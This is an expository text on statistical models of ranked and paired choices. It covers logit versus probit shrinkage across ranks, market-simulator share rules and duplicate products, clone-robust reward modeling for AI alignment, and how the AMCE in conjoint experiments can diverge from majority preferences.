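With unlimited data, a logit model fitted to first choices gives option 1 a score of 2.21 and option 2 a score of 1.27, with option 3 fixed at 0. Fitting the model to full rankings lowers these scores to 1.85 and 0.88. An analyst who saw these drops of 17% and 31% might well blame respondents for picking their second choices carelessly.

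The second choices look noisier because they come from people selected by their first choice. In the whole population, 87.5% of people prefer option 1 to option 3, but only 80% of those who rank option 2 first do. People who rank option 2 first tend to have an unfavorable error for option 1, which also makes them less likely to prefer it to option 3. With Gumbel errors, a person's first choice doesn't help predict how they order the rest, because the equivalent exponential race is memoryless. Uniform errors lack this property, so the selection looks like extra noise in a logit fit.

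The table compares the true probabilities with each fit's predictions. The first-choice rows come from Yan and Yoo, and the pairwise rows follow from their ranking probabilities and fitted scores.

| | True | First-choice fit | Full-ranking fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 ranked first | 66.7% | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Option 2 ranked first | 26.0% | 26.0% | 24.8% |
| Option 3 ranked first | 7.3% | 7.3% | 10.3% |
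| 1 preferred to 2 | 71.9% | 71.9% | 72.4% |
| 1 preferred to 3 | 87.5% | 90.1% | 86.4% |
| 2 preferred to 3 | 71.9% | 78.1% | 70.7% |

The first-choice fit matches first choices exactly but overstates how often people prefer each of the first two options to option 3. The full-ranking fit is slightly off on first choices but much closer on pairwise preferences. It also better estimates the ratio between the first two utilities, giving 2.09 when the true value is 2, compared with 1.74 from the first-choice fit. Which fit is better depends on what the analyst wants to predict.

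All the scores shrink when option 3 is the zero point, but the gap between options 1 and 2 grows slightly, from 0.94 to 0.96. A policy trained on these scores would therefore barely change. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty weight of 0.2, it would choose option 1 about 99% of the time under either fit.

### How large the effect is in simulations

Yan and Yoo also simulated this survey 10,000 times at each of several sample sizes and noise distributions. With Gumbel noise, the test of equal coefficients rejected equality about 5% of the time, the expected false-positive rate. With normal noise, it rejected equality in 20% of surveys of 100 people and 78% of surveys of 500. Hausman and Ruud's model gave an average $\sigma_2$ of about 0.67, which would usually suggest that second choices were much noisier than first choices. A two-peaked noise distribution lowered the average to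 0.46.

In a second experiment, each option had three features with true coefficients of 1, −1 and 1. With normal noise and 500 people, the first coefficient averaged 1.10 when Yan and Yoo used only first choices, 1.00 with the top two ranks, 0.94 with the top three and 0.90 with the full ranking of five options. The other two coefficients changed by nearly the same proportion, so the estimated trade-offs between features stayed within about 1% of their true values. In this experiment, assuming the wrong noise distribution produced the same uniform shrinkage that researchers had attributed to carelessness.

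The third experiment used preferences estimated from a real survey about electricity suppliers. With normal noise, moving from first choices to full rankings reduced the coefficients on contract length and on having a well-known supplier by 20%, but reduced the price coefficient by only 15%. The estimated value of a well-known supplier fell from 1.73 to 1.63 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the true value was 1.66. So assuming the wrong noise distribution can also distort trade-offs, although the distortion here was small.

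The effect was weaker when utilities were larger relative to the noise. Yan and Yoo argue that the test is better understood as testing independence of irrelevant alternatives, in the choice-model sense, than as testing whether people rank coherently. They also object to letting coefficients differ by rank, because no distribution of errors around a single set of utilities produces a model with that feature. Such a model describes someone who makes a new decision with new errors at each rank, so it is unclear which rank's coefficients represent that person's preferences.

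These simulations show that the shrinkage can occur without careless ranking, but they can't establish whether respondents in any particular survey ranked carefully, because nobody observes the true noise.

### Fitting a probit to the same rankings

One way to separate the two explanations is to change the noise distribution and see whether the shrinkage goes away. Nair, Bhat and colleagues did this in *On the use of probit based models for ranking data analysis*, using the rank-ordered probit, which assumes normal errors. The probability of a ranking in this model isn't a product of separate choice probabilities, because the errors behind the first choice also affect the later ones. This makes the model harder to compute, and researchers have rarely used it.

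Nair and colleagues first simulated surveys in which 500 people ranked eight options. When the noise was normal, uniform or logistic, the logit coefficients shrank as they added ranks, while the probit coefficients shrank much less. The logit also became worse at predicting first choices in new data, which is the usual reason for collecting rankings. When the noise was Gumbel, the logit coefficients were stable and the probit coefficients grew as they added ranks. The probit can therefore also produce a false pattern, in the opposite direction, but it was more robust across the four distributions.

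Nair and colleagues then fitted both models to two real surveys. In the first, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. Under both models, the estimated noise generally increased at lower ranks, but the increases were smaller under the probit. They were significant at the 10% level for three ranks under the logit and for none under the probit. Nair and colleagues take these results as very strong evidence that the logit form caused the shrinkage. That seems too confident, because with only 91 students a real decline in reliability could easily fail to reach significance.

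The second survey has 903 observations from operators of Hong Kong's public light buses, who ranked four hypothetical vehicles. Noise again grew much less under the probit than under the logit, but in this survey the growth was still significant at the 5% level. Nair and colleagues conclude that people may have ranked the lower options somewhat less reliably and that the logit greatly exaggerates this drop in reliability. In both surveys, the probit also fitted the full rankings significantly better than the logit.

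This evidence favors Yan and Yoo's explanation for much, but not all, of the shrinkage. This conclusion depends on the probit being roughly right. If the true noise were Gumbel, the probit's tendency to inflate coefficients at lower ranks could hide real carelessness.

### When the trade-offs change as well

Neither explanation requires coefficients to shrink evenly, but the simplest form of carelessness does, because more noise brings every coefficient closer to zero. In some surveys, the coefficients do not shrink evenly.

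Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, analyzed how 413 physicians ranked eight life-sustaining treatments by how likely they would be to withdraw them, using a model that gave each treatment a score. Scores from the top four ranks differed clearly from scores from the lower ranks (chi-square = 74.3, 7 degrees of freedom), but the standard deviation of the scores fell only about 5%, from 0.81 to 0.77. At the lower ranks, scores relative to antibiotics fell for the treatments physicians were most willing to withdraw, and stayed the same or fell further for those they were least willing to withdraw. Extra noise would have brought both groups' scores closer to that of antibiotics.

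The order of the treatments was the same at both stages except for a few swaps between close neighbors. Allison and Christakis therefore saw little danger in using the full rankings. If the lower ranks had looked unreliable, they would have treated the lower-ranked options as tied, which still records that the top options beat them but discards the order among them.

They also note a third possible cause, which is that differences between people can make a single model look unstable even if each person's preferences are the same at every rank. The 100 rankings in the previous section are an extreme case of this, since they involve neither carelessness nor the wrong error distribution.

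The holiday survey by Giergiczny and colleagues gives more detail on trade-offs. In it, 822 students at the University of Warsaw completed nine sessions of 16 tasks, ranking four holidays in each task. In some sessions they picked the best holiday, then the best of those left, and so on. In others they alternated between picking the best and the worst.

When students picked the best each time, the scale was 1 for the first choice, 0.83 for the second and 0.87 for the third. This drop is modest and does not grow steadily with each choice. Because the researchers had full rankings, they could also code the same answers as if students had picked the best, then the worst, then the better of the remaining two, which gave scales of 1, 1.00 and 0.57. Rankings from the sessions with alternating questions gave almost the same numbers under each coding. The apparent noise depended on how the researchers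 coded the rankings and hardly at all on how students had made them, which is hard to explain if carelessness was the main cause.

Letting the scale vary did not make the ranks agree, however. A model with separate coefficients at each rank fitted much better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 692 for 38 extra parameters. Giergiczny and colleagues also compared how much money students would give up for each of 16 features. For eight features, the value was significantly higher in first choices than in second choices, by an average of 44% of the first-choice value. The other eight showed no significant difference. Compared with third choices, first choices gave higher values for four features and lower values for five.

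Pooling all the ranks dilutes these differences. Compared with first choices alone, the pooled model with varying scale gave significantly lower values for four of the 16 features, by an average of 22%. The other 12 features did not differ significantly, so that average overstates the typical change. The values kept the same sign at every rank. Giergiczny and colleagues report that their results held in mixed logit models, which allow preferences to vary between people, so differences in taste are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

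Two British transport surveys in the same study asked people to pick only the best and worst of three options. Among 916 rail commuters, the estimated values of WiFi and ticket type changed sign between best and worst choices in some models, although not every estimate was significant. Among 391 rail and bus commuters, the differences were smaller, but crowding mattered more in choosing the worst option and average delay more in choosing the best. Giergiczny and colleagues suggest that people may concentrate on unpleasant features when choosing the worst option. If so, people weigh features somewhat differently in the two choices, and correcting for noise will not remove that difference.

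### Estimating preferences without a noise distribution

Researchers can also avoid choosing a noise distribution. Hausman and Ruud's earlier method recovers the ratios between coefficients even when the assumed distribution is wrong, but it works only for continuous features such as price. According to Yan and Yoo, it gave some evidence that estimates stayed steady across ranks, which suggests that the noise assumption was a cause of the original shrinkage.

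Yan and Yoo (2017), in *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data*, extended this idea to surveys with mostly discrete features, as long as at least one feature is continuous. Their method breaks each ranking into pairs and looks for coefficients that give a higher predicted utility to the option people rank higher. It fixes the size of one coefficient at 1 because, without an assumed noise distribution, the data can't determine the overall scale. The basic version's error falls with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many people instead of the usual four. A smoothed version comes closer to the usual rate but requires further assumptions.

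The method assumes that one option has a higher utility than another exactly when people are more likely to rank it higher. With full rankings, the estimated order therefore matches the majority's preference on every pair. The analyst doesn't have to assume a shape for the noise, but using the method is still a choice about how to combine people's preferences. The result also doesn't show how predictable people's choices are.

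## Market simulators: first-choice, Bradley-Terry-Luce and logit shares from one survey

Market researchers need to know how predictable people's choices are, because they use surveys to forecast how many customers each product will win. Their main tool is conjoint analysis. Respondents see several versions of a product, such as watches that differ in color, shape and price, and pick the one they would buy. They repeat this task a dozen or more times. A model, usually a logit, estimates how much utility people get from each feature, and the utilities of a product's features add up to the product's utility. *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser, Eggers and Selove, 2019) cites an estimate of 18,000 conjoint studies a year.

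Researchers commonly estimate each respondent's utilities with hierarchical Bayes, which supplements that person's few answers with information about how preferences vary across the sample. This is a mixture model with a continuum of types, so it produces many sets of utilities. A program called a market simulator turns them into a forecast by applying a choice rule to each person's utilities and averaging the results. Because the simulator applies the rule after estimation, researchers can try several rules on the same utilities and see how much the rule alone changes the forecast.

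### Three rules for one respondent

Suppose a respondent's utilities for products A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1. The first-choice rule gives this person's whole choice to A. The logit rule makes each product's share proportional to the exponential of its utility. A third rule, which QuestionStar's *What Do Market Simulations Do?* names after Bradley, Terry and Luce, divides each raw utility by the sum of the three. The table gives the shares of A, B and C in rounded percentages.

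| Rule | Utilities 3, 2, 1 | 10 added to each | Each doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| "Bradley-Terry-Luce" | 50 / 33 / 17 | 36 / 33 / 31 | 50 / 33 / 17 |
| Logit | 67 / 24 / 9 | 67 / 24 / 9 | 87 / 12 / 2 |

Adding 10 to every utility changes the Bradley-Terry-Luce shares but not the first-choice or logit shares. This is a serious flaw in the Bradley-Terry-Luce rule, because choices reveal only differences between utilities. The problem is obvious when some utilities are negative. Orme's *Pros & Cons of Market Simulations Using RFC vs. HB Draws* uses an ice-cream example with utilities of 0.55 for a chocolate cone, −0.05 for a chocolate cup and −0.25 for a vanilla bowl. Dividing each by their sum, as the rule requires, would give "shares" of 220%, −20% and −100%.

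Despite its name, the Bradley-Terry-Luce rule differs from the Bradley-Terry model. If A has a utility of 3 and B has a utility of 2, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a 73% chance of beating B, while the Bradley-Terry-Luce rule, which uses raw utilities, gives 60%. The two would agree only if 3 and 2 were strengths $e^u$ instead of utilities $u$.

Doubling every utility changes only the logit shares. Sawtooth Software, which makes conjoint programs, lets users choose a number to multiply the utilities by, which it calls the exponent. A small enough exponent makes the logit shares nearly equal, and a large enough one reproduces the first-choice rule.

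### A hundred respondents

The exponent changes the gaps between one respondent's shares but never their order, though it can change the order of shares across a population. In the earlier example of 100 people, 40 rank the options A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A and 25 rank them B, C, A. Suppose each person's utilities are 3, 2 and 1 for their first, second and last choices.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
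| First-choice | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| "Bradley-Terry-Luce" | 30.0% | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Logit | 32.0% | 35.0% | 33.0% |
| Logit, utilities doubled | 35.6% | 30.5% | 33.9% |

Doubling the utilities turns the logit's order from B, C, A into A, C, B, although nobody's relative preferences have changed. With a small exponent $k$, a person's logit share for option $i$ among $n$ options is roughly

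$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{k}{n}\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

where $\bar u$ is that person's average utility. Averaged over people, these shares follow average utility, which favors B here. With a large exponent, they follow first choices, which favor A. A developer who multiplies a single reward model's scores by a constant cannot reverse their order in this way. The reversal requires separate utilities for different people and a rule that averages their choice probabilities.

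Sawtooth Software's *Market Simulator Models* warns that first-choice shares are often more extreme than real market shares, especially for purchases people make with little thought. The first-choice rule also ignores everything below a person's favorite, so its estimates are noisier and require larger samples. Its main advantage is how it treats similar products.

### Duplicate products and randomized first choice

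The logit rule handles duplicates badly because it satisfies the choice-model form of IIA. If an exact copy of B enters the market, the combined share of B and its copy rises from 24% to 39% for the respondent with utilities of 3, 2 and 1. The first-choice rule still assigns that respondent's entire share to A.

Orme measured the effect in a vacation survey of 600 people. One of the six vacations in a simulated market had a 3.32% share. Orme added an exact copy of it and compared the pair's combined share with the original 3.32%. For each person, hierarchical Bayes produces many plausible sets of utilities, called draws, and the simulator can use either the draws or their average.

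| Rule | Increase in combined share |
|---|---|
| Randomized first choice | 0% |
| First-choice, on draws | 0% |
| Randomized first choice, no similarity correction for price | 25% |
| Logit, on draws | 43% |
| Logit, on each person's average utilities | 55% |
| Logit, one set of utilities for everyone | 94% |

The last figure follows from the formula. If a logit gives a product a share of $p$, adding a copy raises the combined share to $2p/(1+p)$, which is 6.43% here, or 94% more. Separate utilities for each person reduce the increase because a small overall share may come mostly from a few people who like the product a lot. If someone already chooses it 90% of the time, adding a copy can raise their combined share by at most 10 percentage points.

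Randomized first choice avoids the problem by adding noise to features instead of products. Orme proposed the method in 1998, and Huber, Orme and Miller refined it in 1999. The simulator generates many choices for each respondent. For each choice, it adds a random error to the utility of every feature, adds up the utilities of each product's features, and records which product has the highest total. A product's share is the fraction of simulated choices in which it comes first.

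In Orme's ice-cream example, chocolate has a starting utility of 0.25, a cone 0.30 and a cup −0.30. On the first trip, errors change these to 0.04, 0.73 and −0.40, so the chocolate cone has a higher total utility than the chocolate cup (0.77 versus −0.36). On the second trip, the utilities become 0.03, 0.15 and 0.18, and the cup has the higher total (0.21 versus 0.18).

Both chocolate products receive the same chocolate error on each trip. Over 100,000 trips, their utilities have a correlation of 0.50 with each other and none with the vanilla bowl's utility. They therefore take more customers from each other than from the bowl. Two exact copies share all their errors, so their utilities are identical and they split the trips that one of them would have won alone.

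The method becomes the first-choice rule if the errors are set to zero, and the logit if independent Gumbel errors for each product replace the feature errors. Researchers can also combine feature and product errors to control how much extra share a duplicate gets. Orme thinks duplicates probably do gain some share in real markets.

The method accounts for similarity only when products share exactly the same feature. If a survey lists Diet Coke and Coke Zero as different brands, their brand errors are independent, even if customers find them very similar. Draws from hierarchical Bayes can capture this similarity, because people who like one also tend to like the other.

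### How well the rules predict choices

Researchers test simulators on holdout questions, which they leave out when estimating the utilities. According to Sawtooth Software's *Randomized First Choice*, the method of that name predicted holdout shares better than the company's other rules in the data set that Huber, Orme and Miller examined. The company sells the method, and in a later test one of the other rules slightly outperformed it.

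That test used the vacation survey from a 2016 modeling competition. Orme, Sawtooth Software's president, used utilities from the 600 respondents to predict the choices of 600 other people, who answered 21 questions with four vacations each, some of them very similar to one another. Orme tuned the exponent for each rule. R-squared, where 1 would be a perfect fit, was 0.909 for the logit on draws, 0.907 for randomized first choice, and 0.900 for the logit on average utilities.

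These differences are very small, yet the same rules make widely different predictions when a duplicate enters the market. The R-squared covers all 21 questions together, so a rule can score well and still be badly wrong about a particular new product. Tuning also removes differences in scale, which makes the rules look more alike than they would at their default settings.

A rule can fit well overall and still make odd predictions. Orme simulated 18 products at the same middle price and then changed the price of one. The first-choice rule, applied to draws, predicted that this product would sell better at the fourth of five price levels than at the third.

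### When scale changes the right decision

Scale can affect which watch a company should make, even though it doesn't affect how much extra a person would pay for a silver watch instead of a gold one.

Hauser and colleagues surveyed 1,044 people about smartwatches. They varied whether people saw realistic images or mostly text, and whether people had a small chance of winning a watch and cash worth $500 in total, with the prize depending on their answers. Three weeks later, everyone chose one of 12 watches or none in a task designed to resemble a real purchase.

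With the scale set to 1 for the basic survey, which had text and no incentive, it was 0.86 for the survey with images and incentives. In the later task, the scale was 0.35 for people who had taken the basic survey and 0.61 for those who had taken the other. People answered the basic survey more consistently, but their answers correctly predicted 24% of the later choices, compared with 39% for the survey with images and incentives.

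The researchers then simulated a market with two firms. The first firm chooses a silver or gold watch, then the second does, and both adjust their prices until neither can gain by changing its own. About two-thirds of respondents prefer silver, and the first firm should choose silver at either scale below. The table gives the second firm's profit per potential customer, ignoring costs.

| Second firm's choice | Scale 0.4 | Scale 0.8 |
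|---|---|---|
| Silver | $112.60 | $72.70 |
| Gold | $106.60 | $81.20 |

The second firm should copy the first at the lower scale and make a gold watch at the higher scale, although the relative preferences are identical in both columns. The two choices are equally profitable at a scale of about 0.6, so the firm should choose gold if it uses either survey's original scale (1 or 0.86). After a correction based on the later task, it should choose silver if it uses the basic survey, while the better survey's scale is close to 0.6.

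If the true scale is 0.8, a second firm that mistakenly chooses silver loses $8.50 per potential customer. In a market of 11.9 million watches, this comes to about $100 million. A firm that simulates the market with the first-choice rule is in effect assuming an infinite scale.

Selove and Hauser (2010), in *How Does Incorporating Price Competition into Market Simulators Affect Product Design Decisions?*, explain why noise makes copying a competitor's product more attractive. Customers with a strong preference for one color don't switch for a small discount, so firms that sell different colors compete less on price. If choices are noisy, customers respond less to both color and price, so selling a different color does little to soften price competition. Margins are already high, so losing even a few customers by choosing the less popular color is expensive.

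Their example uses grey and red jackets and a survey of only 19 students. A firm that overestimates the scale makes a red jacket and earns $104.64, although a grey one would have earned $108.30. The firm's simulator had forecast only $76.08, so the firm would probably think it had chosen well.

All these results depend on knowing the true scale. The later smartwatch task was still a survey, so it only approximates how people behave in shops.

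### Near-duplicates in reward data

Duplicates distort a market simulator's shares after estimation, but in reward modeling they distort the fitted rewards themselves. Developers often generate responses with language models, which can produce many versions of the same answer. When people compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, so each version counts as a separate opponent.

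*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three types of people. The table lists the strengths $e^u$ that each type assigns to three responses.

| Response | 40% of people | 30% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| b | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| c | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Across the population, response a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. Response a has the highest average win rate and therefore the highest reward. Adding an exact copy of c moves b into first place, because b usually beats the copy and a usually loses to it.

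Adding a copy of c to the data can change the trained policy substantially. Suppose the reference policy gives each kind of response a probability of one third, with c and its copy sharing theirs, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the original pairs produce a policy that gives 72% probability to a and 22% to b. With the copy included, the policy gives 25% to a and 68% to b, although no one's preferences have changed.

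A developer can merge exact copies before training. Near-copies, such as two responses that differ by a synonym, are harder to deal with. Procaccia and colleagues therefore propose a condition called robustness to approximate clones. They represent each response as a point in space, for instance by its embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes a text's meaning. Let $r$ be the reward fitted to a set of responses and $r'$ the reward fitted after adding a response $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of an existing response $x$. For every tolerance $\delta>0$, there must be an $\epsilon>0$ small enough that

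$$|r'(x)-r'(x')|\le\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad |r(y)-r'(y)|\le\delta\ \text{ for every original response } y$$

The condition applies when the win rates in the data equal the true ones. If they differ, an additional response may be informative about the original. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit fails the condition, as the example shows.

Their solution is to give less weight to responses in crowded regions. The weight $w(x)$ is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to $x$ than to any other response in the data. The reward then minimizes

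$$-\sum_{x,y}w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x\succ y)\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

where $p(x\succ y)$ is the win rate of $x$ over $y$ and the last term keeps the rewards finite. For example, if the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a response at (0.9, 1) takes most of the weight from its neighbor at (1, 1), leaving the neighbor with 0.025 and giving the newcomer 0.395. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

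Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method satisfies their condition if each person's reward changes smoothly with a response's position. The fitted rewards rank responses by a weighted Borda count, in which beating two near-copies counts about as much as beating one response. The method still settles disagreements as Borda does. If the responses are spread evenly over the space, the method gives the same rewards as the ordinary fit.

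They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and also played three types of annotator with preferences like those in the example. A second data set included descriptions focused on restaurants, which are similar to those about food. Each data set had 1,000 comparisons. With ordinary training, romance had the highest average reward in the first data set and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted method, the average rewards barely changed between the two data sets.

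The test shows that the effect can occur with real text, but Procaccia and colleagues designed it to produce a reversal and say it doesn't measure how often clones cause trouble in practice. The weights also depend on how the developer defines the space. In the main test, this was a high-dimensional cube that may include many points that don't correspond to any sensible description of Paris. An unusual response can receive a large weight just because the space around it is empty. Distance is also an imperfect measure of similarity, since adding "not" may hardly move a response but completely change what people think of it.

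Near-duplicates can cause another error that the condition doesn't rule out. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes an example in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features and everyone slightly prefers one of two near-copies. Because the copies have almost the same features, ranking them wrongly adds very little to the training loss. Comparisons between less similar responses determine the weights, and the copy that everyone likes less gets the higher reward. The two rewards are nearly equal, so this outcome is compatible with robustness to approximate clones.

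## Candidate experiments: average effects and majority preferences

Conjoint surveys spread from marketing to political science, where respondents choose between invented politicians instead of products. Each respondent sees several pairs of candidates and picks one from each pair. The researcher randomly assigns every candidate's attributes, such as party, sex and career. Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, described candidates for the US House by six attributes, which allow 4,032 combinations, or profiles.

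With that many profiles, hardly any pair comes up twice, so researchers summarize the answers one attribute at a time. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the standard summary, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). For a candidate's sex, it is the average change in the chance that a respondent picks the candidate when a man replaces a woman and everything else stays the same:

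$$\text{AMCE}=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_i(\text{man},C;\,Z)-Y_i(\text{woman},C;\,Z)\big]$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ picks the candidate and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the candidate's other attributes, and $Z$ is the opponent. The average is over people, other attributes and opponents.

Because the attributes are assigned at random, male and female candidates have the same other attributes and face the same opponents on average. A researcher can therefore subtract the share of female candidates that respondents picked from the share of male candidates they picked. Most researchers run a linear regression that does this for all attributes at once. Unlike a Bradley-Terry fit, this method requires no assumptions about noise or utilities.

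### Five voters, two attributes

Suppose each person has a consistent ranking of all $Q$ profiles, and the experiment draws opponents evenly from them. If person $i$ ranks $b_i(x)$ profiles below $x$, that person picks $x$ with probability

$$\frac{b_i(x)+\tfrac12}{Q}$$

where the half covers the case of an identical opponent. Averaged over people, $b_i(x)$ is the Borda count of $x$. The AMCE for men is therefore the average Borda count of male profiles minus that of female profiles, divided by $Q$. Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, credits this reading to Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik, who published their critique of the AMCE as *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022). They argue that the AMCE mixes the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, and so can point the opposite way from the majority.

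Their example has five voters and two attributes, sex and party:

| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male Republican | Female Democrat |
| 2 | Female Republican | Female Republican |
| 3 | Male Democrat | Male Democrat |
| 4 | Female Democrat | Male Republican |

The first three voters decide by party and break ties in favor of men. The other two prefer women to men and use party to break ties. If a man and a woman belong to the same party, 60% of the voters prefer the man.

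For each of the first three voters, male profiles beat an average of 2 others and female profiles 1, so being a man raises a candidate's chances by 1/4, or 25 points. For the other two, male profiles beat an average of 0.5 others and female profiles 2.5, so being a man lowers the chances by 50 points. The AMCE is 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50 = −5, or 5 points in favor of women. (Abramson and colleagues leave out identical opponents, which makes it 6.7 points.)

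A reward model would give the same result. Suppose the four profiles were responses to a prompt and a developer fitted a Bradley-Terry reward with one weight for sex and one for party. The weights would be about 0.22 in favor of women and 0.85 in favor of Republicans. The model would predict that a woman beats a man of the same party 55% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty weight of 0.2, the trained policy would produce the female Republican 74% of the time and the male Republican 25%. The male Republican is the majority winner and has the most first choices, but the female Republican has the highest Borda count because every voter ranks her second.

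### How large a majority an average can hide

The AMCE does put some limits on how many people prefer men. Suppose each voter either always prefers the man when two candidates differ only in sex, or always prefers the woman. For a voter who prefers men, the effect of being a man is smallest, $1/Q$, if sex only breaks ties, and largest, $1/2$, if sex comes before everything else. The same limits apply in reverse to voters who prefer women. If a share $s$ of voters prefers men, an AMCE of $A$ in favor of men must satisfy

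$$\frac{s}{Q}-\frac{1-s}{2}\;\le\;A\;\le\;\frac{s}{2}-\frac{1-s}{Q}$$

With four profiles and an AMCE of 5 points in favor of women, between 27% and 60% of voters prefer men, so the five voters are the most extreme case possible. With 4,032 profiles and the same AMCE, anywhere from 0% to 90% of voters could prefer men. In an experiment of that size, we could be sure that most voters prefer women only if the AMCE favored women by about 25 points or more.

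These limits cover every possible set of preferences, so they don't measure how often real averages and majorities disagree. But they do mean that a small AMCE isn't evidence about the majority without further assumptions.

### Vote shares and victories

Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto defended the AMCE instead as a measure of how an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote. The example with five voters supports this reading. Against opponents drawn evenly from the four profiles, women average 52.5% of the vote and men 47.5%, a difference of exactly 5 points. The reading holds whatever voters' preferences are, provided that the voters and candidates in the experiment resemble those in the election.

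But an election poses several questions, and the five voters give different answers to them:

| Question | Answer for the five voters |
|---|---|
| How does being a man change a candidate's average vote share against one opponent? | −5 points |
| How does it change the chance of winning against one opponent? | +25 points |
| How much higher is men's average vote share if all four candidates run at once? | +10 points |
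| How many voters prefer the man if both candidates are from the same party? | 60% |

The first two answers differ because men win most contests narrowly but lose one by a wide margin. Of the four possible contests between a man and a woman, men win three, each by 3 votes to 2. In the fourth, the female Republican beats the male Democrat 5 to 0. Women therefore get more votes in total, 11 to 9, even though men win more contests. In the four-way race, only first choices count, so the male Republican gets three votes and the female Democrat two.

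Imai, who discussed both papers at a conference, thought all their claims about the AMCE were true and saw the dispute as being about which quantity matters. *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (2021) similarly distinguishes learning what respondents prefer from estimating how an attribute affects which candidate they select. The AMCE is the right quantity for a party that wants as many votes as possible in two-way contests, but not for a party that wants to win a single seat or a researcher who wants to know whether most voters prefer men.

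Bansak and coauthors also considered the chance of winning and the share of voters who prefer an attribute. Both depend on a majority rule, so researchers can't estimate them from a simple difference between averages and need a model of voters' preferences.

### The choice of opponents

The AMCE also depends on which candidates the researcher invents. For the same five voters, it would favor men by 10 points if both candidates always came from the same party, as in a primary, and women by 20 points if they always came from different parties. An even mix of profiles makes these two situations equally common, which gives the original average of 5 points in favor of women. With the voters' preferences unchanged, the AMCE would favor men if more than about 79% of the invented candidates belonged to one party.

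De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai point out this dependence on the mix of profiles, and Imai advises against using an even mix without a reason. A Bradley-Terry reward also depends on the mix when the model doesn't fit the data.

When an attribute has more than two levels, the AMCE comparing two of them also depends on the others. In an experiment on immigration, respondents chose between two applicants whose command of English had four levels. The AMCE of broken rather than fluent English depends partly on how both fare against applicants who used an interpreter. This is the Borda count's failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, in the voting-theory sense. In 2024, Abramson and coauthors proposed using only direct comparisons between the two levels instead. *Conjoint experiments*, a guide to the marginaleffects software, calculates both measures. The table gives the direct-comparison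 measure as the share who chose the less fluent applicant minus 50 points, because this would equal the AMCE if the attribute had only two levels.

| English, compared with fluent | AMCE | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | −6.8 points | −9.3 points |
| Tried but unable | −12.8 points | −12.4 points |
| Used interpreter | −16.6 points | −13.9 points |

The order is the same, but the gap between broken English and an interpreter falls by about half, from 9.7 points to 4.6. But direct comparisons do not solve the majority problem. Among the five voters, men get only 45% of the votes in direct contests with women, because the candidates in these contests may also belong to different parties.

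Collecting rankings instead of single choices seems to matter much less. Robinson and colleagues asked some respondents to choose between two profiles and others to rank three, four or six, then broke the rankings into pairs. The estimated effects were similar, but standard errors were 12–13% smaller with three profiles and up to 55% smaller with six. Breaking rankings into pairs assumes a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, in the choice-model sense. Violations stayed below 25% even with six profiles, and excluding the respondents who violated the assumption hardly changed the estimates.

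### Estimating preferences person by person

To count how many people prefer an attribute, a researcher needs to know each person's preference. *Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments* estimates a separate effect for each respondent. For the five voters, these effects would show that a majority prefers men, by three to two. In a real survey with only a few questions per person, each estimate would be very noisy.

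Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, pool information across similar people. They use a neural network to predict how much each respondent values each attribute, based on characteristics such as party, age and education. They feed these predictions into a logit model of choice and train the network so that the model fits respondents' actual choices. In three published experiments, the logit's average effects were nearly indistinguishable from the usual AMCEs, but the estimates also describe how preferences vary across respondents.

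In the first experiment, by Saha and Weeks, 1,191 people each judged three pairs of candidates. The average effect of a candidate's sex was small and not statistically significant, but the model estimates that 83% of respondents prefer women. Sex accounts for only about 3% of the variation in how much a respondent likes different candidates, compared with 66% for policy agenda. On these estimates, most people have a slight preference that rarely decides their vote. The average also leans toward women, so it agrees with the majority, unlike in the example of the five voters. Empathy has an average effect near zero for a different reason: 49% of respondents favor it in a candidate and 51% oppose it.

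There are two reasons to treat the 83% with caution. First, *Estimands*, a guide to software for this method, advises reporting such shares only if each person answered at least five questions and personal characteristics explain at least 35% of the variation in preferences. Saha and Weeks asked three questions. Second, as Acharya and colleagues acknowledge, the network estimates the average preference of people with the same characteristics. A minority with strong preferences can therefore determine the sign of the estimate for the whole group. If the five voters had identical characteristics, the model would give each of them a weight of 0.22 in favor of women, and the estimated share who prefer women would be 100%, even though 60% prefer men.

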